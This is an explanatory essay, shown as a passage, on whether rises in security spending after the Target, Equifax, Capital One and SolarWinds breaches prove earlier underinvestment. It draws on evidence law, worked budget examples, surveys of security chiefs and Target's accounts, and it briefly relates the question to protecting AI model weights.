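# Security spending after major breaches as evidence of earlier underinvestment

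## What is the argument from post-breach spending, and what would it have to show?

A post-breach jump is a rise in a company's security spending, security staff or board oversight after a publicly known breach of its computer systems. Legislators, journalists and consultants often take such a jump as proof of earlier underinvestment. They reason that because the company found the money after a costly attack, it must have been spending too little before. Outsiders seldom see a company's security budget or its private estimates of risk, so a jump is one of the few signs they get.

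The standard examples include the breaches at three American companies, Target, Equifax and Capital One. In November and December 2013, thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, along with the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of up to 70 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). In 2017, a breach at Equifax, which compiles credit histories, exposed personal data on 148 million people, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). The bank Capital One (2019) disclosed that in March 2019 an outsider had obtained data on about 106 million people, mostly credit card applicants.

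In the fourth case, a different kind of theft, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service used network management software sold by SolarWinds to get into the networks of several federal agencies, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, GAO reported, and the intruders chose a smaller group of them for espionage. The campaign was discovered in late 2020. Each of the four breaches was followed by announcements of some combination of new security spending, new security chiefs and new board oversight.

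### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The company could have afforded the new spending before the breach.
2. It spent the money only after it had suffered the loss.
3. So the earlier budget was too small.

*Reactive cyber-security measures are much more expensive and less effective*, from the consultancy Analysys Mason, describes the same sequence as a cycle. Underinvestment allows an attack to succeed, the budget then jumps, and attention and money decline over the following years until the next attack. Senator John D. Rockefeller drew a similar lesson from the Target breach, telling a hearing in March 2014 that it should be a "clarion call" to businesses to invest, according to the insurance information firm Advisen (2014).

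The first two steps are usually easy to grant. A company that can pay for better security just after a breach, when it is also paying for lawyers and credit monitoring, could probably have paid for it a year earlier. But the conclusion also requires that the company already knew, or could cheaply have found out, what it learned from the breach. People who make the argument tend to leave this premise unstated.

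Courts faced this gap in nineteenth-century accident cases. *Forma Scientific v. Biosera and the Admissibility of Evidence* (2000), Wadsworth's casenote on a Colorado product liability dispute, quotes an English decision of 1892 about a place that had stood unfenced for a hundred years. Someone falls, the owner puts up a fence, and the injured person's lawyer offers the fence as proof that the owner had been negligent all along. The judge thought this unfair. Baron Bramwell, another English judge, had mocked the same inference in a railway case of 1869, saying it amounted to holding that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore stated the missing premise almost exactly. In a passage Wadsworth reproduces, he argued that a place's mere capacity to injure creates no liability; the danger must be one that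 "could have been known to an owner using reasonable diligence and foresight".

The US Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) bars a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence, but allows their use for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant denies it. The drafters' notes give the example of an aircraft maker that redesigned a shaft after a crash. The court let the jury hear about the new design as evidence that a safer one had been possible. The same distinction can reasonably be applied to security budgets. A jump in spending after a breach is decent evidence for step one but, taken alone, poor evidence for step three.

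Later repairs are poor evidence of earlier fault, but they are still evidence, and the court rule excluding them does not show otherwise. According to the same notes, the inference from repair to fault "is still a possible one", and irrelevance alone would not justify keeping it from a jury. The stronger reason for the rule is that owners would put off repairs if every repair counted as an admission of fault. That is a good reason for a court to exclude the evidence, but it does not apply to someone who only wants to know whether Equifax spent too little.

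The hundred years also matter, because a century without a fall is itself a reason to think the place safe. A company whose own auditors had warned about a gap, or whose competitors had already lost data through a similar one, is in a much weaker position than that landowner. The House committee's Republican staff placed Equifax in that position, concluding that the company could have prevented the breach by acting on its "observable security issues". If they were right, the case against Equifax rests on the problems having been observable before the breach, and the later spending adds little to it. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, took the opposite line when he told senators that the company was re-examining its old judgments "with the benefit of hindsight and new information". People and companies under criticism have a motive to offer that defence, but it may also be true.

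*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) models a firm that chooses its exposure to cyber risk in advance. In the benchmark case, a successful attack should change neither the firm's policies nor its reputation, because the firm had already taken the possibility of an attack into account. This case assumes that everyone concerned is rational and fully informed, that the firm is not short of money, and that past events have no lingering effects of their own. A voluntary jump in security spending after a breach therefore suggests that at least one of these conditions failed. It does not show which one, and only some of the possible failures count as neglect.

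### Two kinds of underinvestment

Whether spending was "too small" also depends on whose losses count. Private underinvestment means spending less on security than would have served the firm's own interest, given what it knew or could easily have learned. Social underinvestment means spending less than would be best when losses to customers and other outsiders, which economists call externalities, count as well. A firm can spend enough to serve its own interest and still spend too little by the social standard.

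A small invented example makes the difference plain. A shop stores its customers' card details, and its managers put the chance of a breach at 5 percent a year. A monitoring system costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 1 percent. A breach would cost the shop $20 million and would cost customers and their banks another $80 million. The accounting professor Lawrence Gordon gave a congressional subcommittee the standard rule for such cases: the expected benefit of a security investment is the potential loss multiplied by the fall in its probability (Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*). For the shop alone that is

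0.04 × $20 million = $0.8 million a year,

well below the price. For everyone together it is

0.04 × $100 million = $4 million a year,

twice the price. The managers who turn the system down have looked after their owners correctly and have left the whole group $2 million a year worse off.

Suppose the breach then happens and the shop buys the system. At least three histories fit that purchase:

- Investigators find that the yearly chance had really been 15 percent, which the system would cut to 3 percent. The shop's own saving becomes 0.12 × $20 million, or $2.4 million, and the system now pays for itself. The managers have learned something.
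- A regulator makes the shop compensate outsiders for future breaches, so that its own loss from one would be $60 million. The saving is 0.04 × $60 million, again $2.4 million, though nobody's estimate of the risk has moved.
- The managers had the 15 percent figure in a drawer all along. They were passing up $0.4 million a year of their owners' money, net of the system's price, and only this history is private underinvestment.

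The budget rises by $2 million in every version.

The phrase "could cheaply have learned" can also be quantified. Suppose the managers' 5 percent was an average of two possibilities, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure was 15 percent and a four-in-five chance that it was 2.5 percent. An audit that revealed the true figure would have had a one-in-five chance of leading them to a purchase worth $0.4 million, so it would have been worth $80,000 for a single year's decision. Skipping the audit would have been neglect if it cost $50,000 but not, on this one-year reckoning, if it cost $200,000.

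The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment", meaning spending that suits the firm but falls short of the social optimum. Gordon explained that a firm that invests in security bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The larger the firm's own loss from a breach, the harder it is to defend low spending as rational for the firm, and the evidence on the size of that loss is mixed. Walton College's *To Catch a Breach* points to research that finds little lasting effect of breaches on share prices, which would make the private case for spending weak. But Kamiya and colleagues find that when attackers take personal financial information, shareholders lose much more than the attack's out-of-pocket costs.

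### What the budget figures leave out

Headline figures after a breach often conflate total security spending, incremental spending and the costs of the breach itself. Incremental spending is only the part of the total above what the firm had already planned. Breach costs, such as notifying customers and paying lawyers, belong in neither figure. If a firm spent $100 million last year, had planned $110 million for this year, and announces a $130 million security programme after a breach, the increment is $20 million. Subtracting last year's spending instead would give $30 million, and quoting the whole programme would give $130 million.

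Capital One shows how much the distinction can matter. In its first announcement, the bank forecast $100 million to $150 million of incremental costs for 2019, driven largely by customer notification, credit monitoring, technology and legal support. It also expected to fund any incremental investment in cybersecurity beyond that "within our current budget", so it might do more security work by taking money from something else, without a larger overall budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* gives a figure of $248 million for Target, which could also be mistaken for a security budget. It is the total breach costs that Target had reported up to then.

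To show underinvestment, the argument has to show that an additional dollar of security spending would have been worth more than it cost. The size of the total budget does not settle that. Lack of money is also not always the problem. Target had intrusion detection software, and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, drawing on press reports, described urgent alerts from it that the security team did not act on. A bigger budget might have paid for people to answer those alerts, but it might equally have paid for tools that produced more of them.

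Nobody can observe a prevented loss, and as Gordon told the subcommittee, the better a firm's security, the fewer losses it has to learn from. Managers must therefore justify the security budget by estimating losses that have not occurred, such as those from customers leaving or suing. He added that executives tend to prefer projects that raise revenue to projects that save costs, because the stock market rewards growth. This puts security proposals at a disadvantage, which is a reason to suspect neglect. But he also observed that the same uncertainty about losses can make it sensible to defer some security investments until more evidence arrives, and spending would jump after a breach under that policy too.

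Outsiders have a related problem, because they hear mainly about the shops that were breached. If a hundred shops like the one above have the same budget and each has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a year, five of them will be breached in an average year and make the news. The other ninety-five made the same decision but get no coverage. A year without a breach after a spending increase is just as hard to interpret, because a shop that changed nothing would still have a 95 percent chance of avoiding a breach that year.

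### Rival explanations of a jump

A jump in security spending after a breach does not by itself show that the company had spent too little before. The jump has at least six possible causes, and several can operate in one company at once.

- Neglect. The company knew of the weakness, or could cheaply have found it, and did not act. A report covered by Fortune (2016) compared executives to people who smoke although they know the danger, and its authors thought many executives were willing to wait for an attack and clean up afterwards.
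- Rational updating. The breach showed the risk to be higher than earlier evidence had suggested, and the company raised its budget to match. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, conclude that attacks do cause firms to reassess their risks. They also find attacks more common at firms whose boards pay less attention to risk management, which sits more comfortably with neglect.
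- Compulsion. A regulator or court obliges the company to spend, sometimes through a consent order, a binding agreement to take stated measures. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks describes Equifax as under a court order to spend $1 billion on security. A jump of this sort reflects what the authorities wanted, and they may have been thinking mainly of losses to the public.
- Planned work brought forward. A company that meant to spend $10 million extra in each of three years spends $25 million in the first and $5 million in the second. The first year looks like a conversion. The three-year total has not changed.
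- Reputation management. The company spends, or announces spending, to reassure customers and investors. Some of that money may buy real protection, but its size depends on what the audience wants to hear.
- Overreaction. Fear after the attack pushes the budget above what the risk justifies, in which case the new budget is a bad yardstick for the old one. In another version of their study, Kamiya and colleagues read their evidence as consistent with two changes in the boardroom: a higher estimate of the firm's risk and a lower appetite for risk. Only the higher estimate is learning in the strict sense. The lower appetite could be a correction or a fright.

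The argument from spending also implies that a company that does not raise its security budget after a breach is less likely to have underinvested before it. Leyden (2025) reported IBM survey results in which 49 percent of organisations planned to invest in security after a breach, down from 63 percent a year earlier. Some of those that planned no new investment may already have had adequate budgets, but others may not have taken the breach seriously, and it would be odd to treat their inaction as a sign that they had spent enough.

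### Why AI developers come into the question

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. AI developers have to decide how much to spend on protecting their weights before they know what a theft would cost, as Target and Equifax did with customer records. Much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company, so the amount of security spending that is best for the company may be far below the amount that is best for society.

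Stolen model weights also differ from stolen card numbers in that no one can cancel them. After the Target breach, banks could cancel the stolen cards, and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff noted that the newest batches of card numbers sold for the most because banks had often not yet had time to do so. A developer that raised its security budget after a theft of weights might be rationally revising its view of the risk, but the new spending would protect its next model and do nothing about the stolen one.

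## How do firms set security budgets before they have suffered a loss?

Interviews and surveys of the people who set security budgets suggest that few firms chose a figure by weighing the risk. Most budgets grew out of legal requirements, published standards, the example of other firms and how much money the security chief could persuade the finance chief to approve. A budget set this way can be too small without anyone having decided to accept the risk. People who infer earlier underinvestment from post-breach spending assume that managers had weighed the risk when they set the earlier budget.

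### Frameworks and return calculations

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers. Most worked for large organisations, and 11 worked in government. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and ran from February to October 2015, according to the trade site My TechDecisions. The researchers asked how the security budget had been changing, whether the executive calculated a return on investment, how the conversation went when management pushed back, and whether the firm and its peers were spending too much, too little or about the right amount. IBM, which sells security services, paid for the study and found most of the participants, so the sample may lean towards firms that already took security seriously.

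Of those interviewed, 88 percent said their budgets had risen, and the rest reported no change. Most attributed management's support to widely reported breaches, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. One CISO, whose budget had nearly doubled, said he had never had a request for money turned down and credited "the hype". Budgets were therefore rising in 2015 at firms that had lost nothing themselves. Anyone who compares a breached firm's spending before and after an attack in those years will count some of this general rise as a response to the breach.

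Only a few of the executives used a numerical return to set priorities. One did not want to tell his board that there was a 20 percent chance of a $20 million breach over five years, because he doubted the argument would persuade anyone. Those figures imply an expected loss of $800,000 a year, the kind of number that Gordon's rule requires. A healthcare CISO called return on investment in security "a fallacy". Others calculated returns where they had usable figures. A CISO in finance tested software code for flaws over nine months and concluded that catching them early saved $1 million to $2 million. This was the first return argument for security he had seen that he thought the business side would accept.

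Most of the executives relied on frameworks instead. A framework is a structured list of security practices or risks against which a firm grades itself; the best known in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One healthcare CISO described the steps from such a list to a budget:

1. An outside auditor sorted the firm's weaknesses into categories, and consultants checked the findings.
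2. The CISO rated each risk by its likelihood over the next 18 months and its potential impact, and picked out the top 20.
3. He compared those 20 with the firm's appetite for risk and its willingness to spend.
4. The result was a list of projects, which he took to management.

The firm sets its budget at the third step, and the framework does not specify the amount. *A Large-Scale Firm Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (2024), a conference paper that draws on these interviews, likewise criticizes frameworks for helping a firm decide which tools to buy but not set an appropriate budget. Even the ranking of risks can be less objective than it looks. Another CISO told Moore and colleagues that his team often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which the team believed was the most important.

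While 46 percent of the executives thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security, only 7 percent thought their peers did, and 64 percent said their peers spent too little. If the sample was at all typical, many organisations whose executives were satisfied with their budgets would have looked underfunded to an equally well-informed executive elsewhere.

### Spending to the legal minimum

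Five of the 40 executives felt that senior management gave them too little support. Their firms had had no recent security problems, and management saw no reason to go beyond what regulators required. Most of these executives got more money mainly by pointing to a legal obligation. CISOs with better support also used compliance to win funds, though the most effective avoided basing their case on it. One said that too many programmes aimed for the minimum needed "to get a check mark".

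A smaller European study found that compliance played an even larger role. For *Information Security Investments*, Weishäupl, Yasasin and Schryen interviewed people at 12 organisations in February 2016, seven of them consultancies that advise clients on security spending. Laws and industry rules were the main reasons firms invested and, for many, the only ones. Some interviewees complained that the legal minimum often fell short of what firms needed. Most firms did not treat reputation as important until something had damaged it. The head of one firm's data centre saw only two economic reasons to spend: "Either my reputation is damaged or I am forced externally by laws to act."

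Firms learned from incidents, preferred a quick repair to a lasting one, and seldom reviewed equipment once they had installed it. One firm's security chief explained that small countermeasures came first and a "big fix" had to wait for the next year's budget because there was no money for it during the year. Part of a jump in spending the year after an incident may therefore be for work that staff had identified earlier but could not fund until the new budget.

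The consultants described security spending decisions made on gut feeling, whereas the other firms described risk analyses and comparisons of cost and benefit. Weishäupl and colleagues suggest that the firms may have embellished their accounts, or that the consultants did not see enough of the firms' practice. The consultants also have a reason to find fault with clients' decisions, because they sell help with making them. A sample of twelve organisations is too small to show which account is right. Both groups agreed that firms hardly ever checked whether earlier security spending had worked. Security budgets were also not clearly separated from general IT budgets, so a firm could report a jump in security spending partly by relabelling what it already spent.

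### Following other firms

A manager who cannot calculate the value of a security measure can copy other firms. Economists call this herding. One theory is that managers herd to protect their reputations, since a manager who did what everyone else did can share the blame if a decision goes wrong. Shao, Siponen and Pahnila tested this idea on security managers in Finland in *To Calculate or To Follow Others* (2019). They sent questionnaires to 1,042 companies and analysed 106 replies. Managers who reported a strong reputation were more likely to set aside their own judgment, and those who did so made more use of security standards.

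The result is suggestive, but it does not show that firms copy each other's budgets. The researchers measured investment by how fully an organisation applied a security standard, not by how much it spent. They measured herding by agreement with statements such as "It is not my own preferences that select this information security management standard", but a manager whose regulator or chief executive had imposed the standard would also agree with that. The use of standards was most strongly linked to managers' claims that they could predict the benefits, which supports calculation over copying as the explanation.

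Legal requirements had only a small effect in the Finnish data, but this does not necessarily contradict the European interviews. If nearly every firm in a country faces the same law, the law can lead all of them to spend on security and still explain little of the differences in their spending.

In *Shall We Follow?* (2020), a later article on a Finnish sample of the same size, Shao, Siponen and Liu nonetheless call "let's follow others" an important alternative to weighing costs and benefits. The American interviews give this some support. When Moore and colleagues asked executives to rank the ways they set priorities, "what peers are doing" came last, but industry best practices and frameworks came first. Best practices partly reflect what respected firms already do, so many executives who chose them may have been following their peers without describing it that way.

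### Persuading the finance chief

The CISO seldom controls the firm's money and has to ask for it. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a University of Maryland study for the US Department of Homeland Security, covers both sides of that request through interviews and a survey of senior executives. The interviewed executives mostly expressed cyber risk as an expected loss, but in the survey, firms of every kind had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost. Finance chiefs, who have to approve the request, were less confident than technology and security chiefs that anyone could anticipate breaches or estimate their cost.

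The interviewed executives also gave little or no weight to losses that would fall on outsiders, so even a firm that correctly calculated its own costs and benefits could spend too little on security from society's point of view.

Before a breach, a chief information security officer succeeds by convincing people of the value of security, Jamil Farshchi said in Axios' *Equifax's new head of cyber enjoys direct line to CEO, board* (2018). Equifax hired Farshchi as its security chief after its 2017 breach, and he said of his work there, "I don't have to do that." He had broad approval to add staff and plenty of applicants. But he was describing the job in general and joined Equifax only after the attack, so his account cannot show that the company had refused earlier requests for security money. He also said that any organisation could suffer a breach however much it invested, in a passage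 from Lily Hay Newman's WIRED article reproduced in Boing Boing's *Equifax says it's spent $200m on security since the breach* (2018).

Evidence from other firms fits his account. Gordon and colleagues wrote case studies of Target, the retailer Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They concluded that firms raise security spending immediately and significantly after a major breach, and they read this as a wait-and-see approach to investment. The researchers picked these four firms because they had suffered major breaches, so the cases cannot show how common the approach is. But in the survey, too, the share of the IT budget spent on security was associated with whether the firm had recently had a major breach. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, who studied Israeli firms in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, warn that data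 on security often show more attacks at firms with more precautions, because firms often invest after a breach. Someone who missed that order of events could conclude that precautions attract attackers.

Money was not always the main obstacle before a breach. In the interviews by Moore and colleagues, 40 percent of executives had met some push-back on their plans, and management often doubted that the security team could hire enough people to carry them out. One CISO and his technology chief explained a new plan to the chief executive and got three years' funding at that meeting.

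### Managers who act before a breach

Some firms prepare for losses they have not yet had. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) considers three ways large American public companies might do this: stronger defences, cyber insurance and larger cash reserves. It combines financial accounts with breach records for 2005 to 2018 and with SecurityScorecard's security ratings for October 2022 to October 2023. The ratings tended to worsen in the months before a breach, with more hacker activity and slower repair of known software flaws, so managers who watched them would have had some warning.

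Uninsured firms tended to spend more on technology when their cyber risk was higher, at least in the lower part of the spending distribution, while insured firms showed no significant increase. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that insurance was replacing investment in defences. Insured firms also held less cash, by about 5 percent of their assets, although those at higher risk appeared to hold more than other insured firms.

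These results are uncertain, partly because companies rarely report security spending separately. Oyima-Antseleve estimated technology spending from two much broader items, research and development and general overheads, which also include costs such as drug trials and office rent. The insured firms were also riskier to begin with, so poor defences may have led them to buy insurance rather than the other way round.

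Insurance could still plausibly weaken a firm's incentive to spend on security. Suppose again that the invented shop's $2 million monitoring system saves it $2.4 million a year by cutting the chance of a $20 million loss from 15 percent to 3 percent. If an insurance policy covers $15 million of the loss, the shop's own saving falls to 0.12 × $5 million, or $0.6 million, which is less than the system costs. The insurer could restore the incentive by lowering the premium by 0.12 × $15 million, or $1.8 million, for a shop that installed the system. But it would have to know how good the shop's defences were, and insurers often know much less about this than their customers do.

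### Which habits would produce a jump?

The simplest budget rule is to take last year's figure and add a margin. There is little direct evidence on how many firms set security budgets this way, but the rule would produce large jumps in spending after breaches. Suppose a firm starts with an adequate budget of $10 million and adds 5 percent a year, while the amount it needs grows by 15 percent a year. After five years it spends about $12.8 million and needs about $20.1 million, a gap that opened gradually without anyone choosing it. If a breach then leads managers to rebuild the budget from scratch, spending rises by more than $7 million at once.

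A firm that spends only the legal minimum on security will spend more after a breach if the breach shows that the minimum was too low or if regulators raise it. Stricter rules also apply to competitors that have lost nothing, so their budgets should rise too. A breach can also affect budgets across an industry when firms copy each other. Anthem's breach led other companies to loosen their security budgets. But a firm that copies its peers' budgets might change its own little after a breach if they don't change theirs. When competitors also respond to a breach, comparing them with the breached firm could understate the breach's effect.

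Insurance can hide or delay a jump in security spending after a breach. An insured firm recovers part of its loss, so it has less reason to spend more on defence until the insurer raises the premium or requires better security for renewal. Cash reserves make it easier to pay for new security immediately after an attack, and they don't weaken the case for defence in the same way, because the firm still bears the whole loss.

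Security spending should rise most and fastest after a breach where management had already refused a CISO's request for the money, because the plans and prices were ready before the attack. Such an increase is also better evidence of private underinvestment than other increases, since the firm had been warned. But 64 percent of the executives in the American interviews thought their peers spent too little, and CISOs everywhere can be expected to ask for more than they get. So a refused request counts against management mainly if it identified the weakness the attackers later used.

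## What did Target change after its 2013 breach, and how much of it was new money?

Less than seven weeks after disclosing the theft of about 40 million card numbers, Target announced a $100 million programme of chip-card technology. The company said it had already planned the programme and brought it forward because of the breach. Target did not disclose the cost of its changes to its network and security team, but a larger share of that spending was probably new.

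The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013 with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the cash registers, where it copied card details from the magnetic stripe before Target's system encrypted them. They began sending the data out on 2 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee staff's analysis. Target learned of the theft ten days later from the Justice Department.

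### Defences and warnings before the breach

Target already had a good deal of security before the breach. Finance chief John Mulligan's 2014 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Privacy in the Digital Age*, listed firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and tools to stop data leaving the network. On 20 September 2013, less than eight weeks before the intruders got in, the assessor Trustwave certified that Target met the payment card industry's security standard.

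Mulligan described Target's monitoring in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, his March 2014 testimony to the Commerce Committee. Target's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for staff at a security operations centre to review. The staff opened dozens of cases a day for a closer look.

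Some of the intruders' activity passed this filter and reached the staff. Detection software from the vendor FireEye issued the urgent alerts that the team did not act on, one each time the attackers installed the program that would carry the data out. The first came on 30 November, two days before any data left. Antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. The committee's staff took these details from press reports, but Mulligan confirmed that Target's systems had detected some of the activity and that its security professionals had evaluated it.

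The committee's staff thought the security team could have mistaken the alert, generically labelled "malware.binary", for a false alarm. The team may also have had too few people to follow up every such alert, but Mulligan did not give its size or budget in his testimony.

The earlier warnings are better evidence of neglect. In April and August 2013, Visa published warnings about malware that copies card data from a register's memory, apparently with advice on reducing the risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that Target's own security staff had also raised concerns about weaknesses in the registers, which the thieves later attacked. If management heard those concerns and declined to pay for a fix, that would be strong evidence of neglect, but the committee's staff found it unclear whether Target had done anything in response.

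Target's certificate of compliance with the card industry's security standard is weak evidence in its favour. The standard required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, for remote access to payment networks. But the contractor's login was probably for a billing system that was technically separate from the registers, and a former Target manager said the company rarely asked small contractors for a second proof. Target could therefore have met that requirement and still left open the route the attackers took. It may also have fallen short of the standard despite the certificate, because the attackers may have used a default account in Target's management software, which the standard called for companies to remove or change.

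### The chip-card programme

On 4 February 2014 Target (2014) announced that it would put chip technology in its own store cards and in the card readers at all of its nearly 1,800 American stores by the first quarter of 2015. A chip card contains a small processor that encrypts the data passing to the register, so a thief who steals the number cannot make a working counterfeit. Target put the cost at $100 million and said the date was more than six months ahead of its previous plans. A week later, in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (2014), Mulligan wrote that Target had been working towards the technology "for years" and since the breach had been "accelerating our own $100 million investment".

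On this account, the breach changed only the date of the spending. Suppose Target would otherwise have spent the $100 million half a year later, and suppose money was worth 8 percent a year to it, because it could have earned that much on other projects. The cost of spending early was then

$100 million × 0.08 × 0.5 = $4 million.

The 8 percent is an assumption. The cost would be $2 million at 4 percent and $6 million at 12 percent. At 8 percent it is $4 million, so the announced $100 million is 25 times the amount by which Target's willingness to spend had risen.

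Target may have sped up the installation by more than half a year. By late March it had installed about 10,000 of the new readers, and Mulligan expected to finish every store by September 2014, "six months ahead of schedule". If he meant the schedule announced in February, stores were getting the readers about a year earlier than Target had planned before the breach, and the cost of spending early doubles to $8 million. Target may also have paid more for a rushed installation, and it would have thrown out its old readers sooner.

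All of this depends on how firm the earlier plan was, and the main evidence for the plan is Target's own word. Target did help found the EMV Migration Forum, an industry body that promoted chip cards, in 2012, which is some evidence of a plan before the attack. But joining a forum commits a company to far less than $100 million. Even if the programme would have slipped by another two years without the breach, the breach brought the spending forward by only two and a half years. At 8 percent a year, that cost about $20 million, a fifth of the announced figure.

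The timing of the programme is also little evidence of whether Target had been careless. In written answers printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 113-531*, Mulligan explained that the malware could not have captured the same information from a chip transaction. Target's Canadian stores, where cards had to have chips, escaped the breach. But he also pointed out that the overwhelming majority of American cards had no chip in 2013. A chip reader does not protect a card that has only a magnetic stripe. If Target had finished the programme a year before the attack, the thieves could still have taken most of the 40 million card numbers and all the names and addresses. The readers were of little use to Target until banks issued chip cards, so waiting was a defensible choice.

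### The network, the executives and the security team

Target's less publicised measures were closer to what had gone wrong. Mulligan told the Commerce Committee in March that the company was:

- strengthening the barriers between parts of its network, so that an intruder in one part would find it harder to reach another;
- installing software on its registers that detects malicious programs and stops them from running;
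- extending two-factor authentication to more of the people who logged in.

Each of these changes addressed a step in the attack, so they were reactive investments, but they may not all have been new. Mulligan said Target had "accelerated" the register software, which suggests that it too was already planned.

Target also changed its senior staff. Beth Jacob, chief information officer since 2008, resigned on 5 March 2014, according to eWeek's *Target CIO Resigns, Retailer to Retool Entire Security Approach* (2014). Chief executive Gregg Steinhafel promised to overhaul security and compliance, give the chief information security officer (CISO) a more senior role and look outside the company for a chief compliance officer. The consultant Bob DeRodes became chief information officer in April. In June Target hired Brad Maiorino, who had held a similar post at General Motors, as CISO, reporting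 to DeRodes (Wahba, 2014, *Target poaches GM exec to head information security efforts*). Another General Motors executive, Jacqueline Hourigan Rice, became chief risk and compliance officer in December.

Wahba also wrote that Steinhafel lost his job because of the breach. It was surely one cause, and shareholders had already sued him and the directors over it, but his failing expansion into Canada was a much bigger financial problem. Target's *Form 10-K* (2015), its annual report for the year to January 2015, shows that the Canadian business lost $723 million after tax in fiscal 2013. The breach cost $11 million after tax that year, though most of its costs were still to come. His departure is therefore weak evidence of how seriously the board took security.

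New executives cost little compared with the staff they hire. In 2020 Target said its security organisation had hundreds of experts. Rich Agostino, who joined in 2014 and was by then its CISO, said the company had "more than doubled the size of the team", brought all critical security functions in-house and added round-the-clock threat monitoring.

This may well be the largest part of the increase in Target's security spending after the breach. If the company added 200 specialists at an average of $150,000 a year each (both numbers are invented for illustration), it would spend an extra $30 million every year. One year of that would exceed every estimate above of the cost of speeding up the chip cards.

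But a doubled team doesn't necessarily mean doubled spending, because some of the new employees replaced outside contractors. Suppose a company with 100 security employees and 60 contractors ends the contracts and expands its own staff to 220. Its team has more than doubled, but the number of people doing the work has risen by less than 40 percent. Some of the growth in Target's team would also probably have happened without the breach. Agostino spoke six years after it, and in that period security budgets rose at many firms that had not been breached. Target's online sales grew by more than 30 percent in 2014 alone, which gave it more to protect.

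A larger security team might not have stopped the 2013 theft. The attackers moved the stolen data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Central time, presumably to hide it in normal daytime traffic. Because this was daytime at its Minneapolis headquarters, Target did not need a night shift to notice the transfers. It might have needed more daytime staff or a rule about which alerts to escalate.

### Breach costs and security spending in the accounts

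The largest sums in Target's accounts that carry the breach's name are breach costs, not security spending. The company recorded these amounts, in millions of dollars, for the first two fiscal years:

| | Year to 1 February 2014 | Year to 31 January 2015 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach expenses | 61 | 191 | 252 |
| Expected from insurers | 44 | 46 | 90 |
| Net cost to Target | 17 | 145 | 162 |

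The first year's figure looks small because Target had not yet set anything aside for the card networks' claims over counterfeit cards, as MPR News' *Data breach takes toll on Target profit* (2014) noted. Those claims explain most of the second year's figure. In August 2014 Target said it would record $148 million of expenses in a single quarter to cover the "vast majority" of actual and potential claims (Kell, 2014, *Target to book $148 million in data-breach expenses*). The Congressional Research Service's figure of $248 million appears to be the same running total one quarter earlier, since Target (2015) added $4 million in the last quarter of its fiscal year.

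Many of these expenses were estimates of what Target would eventually pay. By the end of January 2015, it had paid $81 million and still carried a liability of $171 million. Target settled with the states in 2017. The money it paid them is also a breach cost, but spending on any security work the settlement required would count as compelled security spending.

The net cost for the year to January 2015 was about 0.2 percent of Target's $72.6 billion in sales. That excludes the sales lost when customers stayed away. Target (2014) reported that comparable American sales had been growing in the holiday quarter until it announced the breach, and were "meaningfully softer" afterwards. Wahba put the lost sales at hundreds of millions of dollars, but Target lost only its margin on them. At its gross margin of about 29 percent, $300 million of lost sales would have cost it less than $90 million.

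The chip-card programme is hard to justify as protection for Target alone, even against losses of this size. Adding that $90 million to the net cost of $162 million gives about $250 million for the whole breach. To recover its $100 million cost by preventing one such breach, the programme would have had to cut the chance of that breach by 40 percentage points over the life of the equipment. Target presumably had other reasons to buy it, such as less everyday card fraud and an industry that was moving to chips anyway.

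Target's accounts have no separate line for security. The nearest is capital spending on "information technology, distribution and other", which rose from $1,069 million in fiscal 2013 to $1,306 million in fiscal 2014. The $237 million increase could include the whole chip-card programme, but the line also covers warehouses and ordinary computing, and it had already risen by $87 million the year before. Target's total capital spending fell by $100 million in fiscal 2014 because it spent less on new stores and remodelling. An outsider could not identify extra running costs for security either, since the invented $30 million a year for extra security staff would be only about 0.2 percent of the $14.45 billion that Target spent on selling, general and administrative expenses.

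## What did Equifax spend after 2017, and how much of it was for security?

Equifax planned $1.25 billion of new spending on technology and security for 2018 to 2020, later reported $1.5 billion, and by 2026 put the whole programme at $3 billion. All three figures cover both security and a general rebuild of the company's computer systems, and security probably accounted for less than half of the $1.25 billion. What Equifax knew before the attack is better evidence of neglect, because some of the failures behind the breach would have cost very little to fix.

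### The missed warning

On 7 September 2017 Equifax announced a data breach affecting 143 million consumers. The final count was 148 million, or 56 percent of American adults, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

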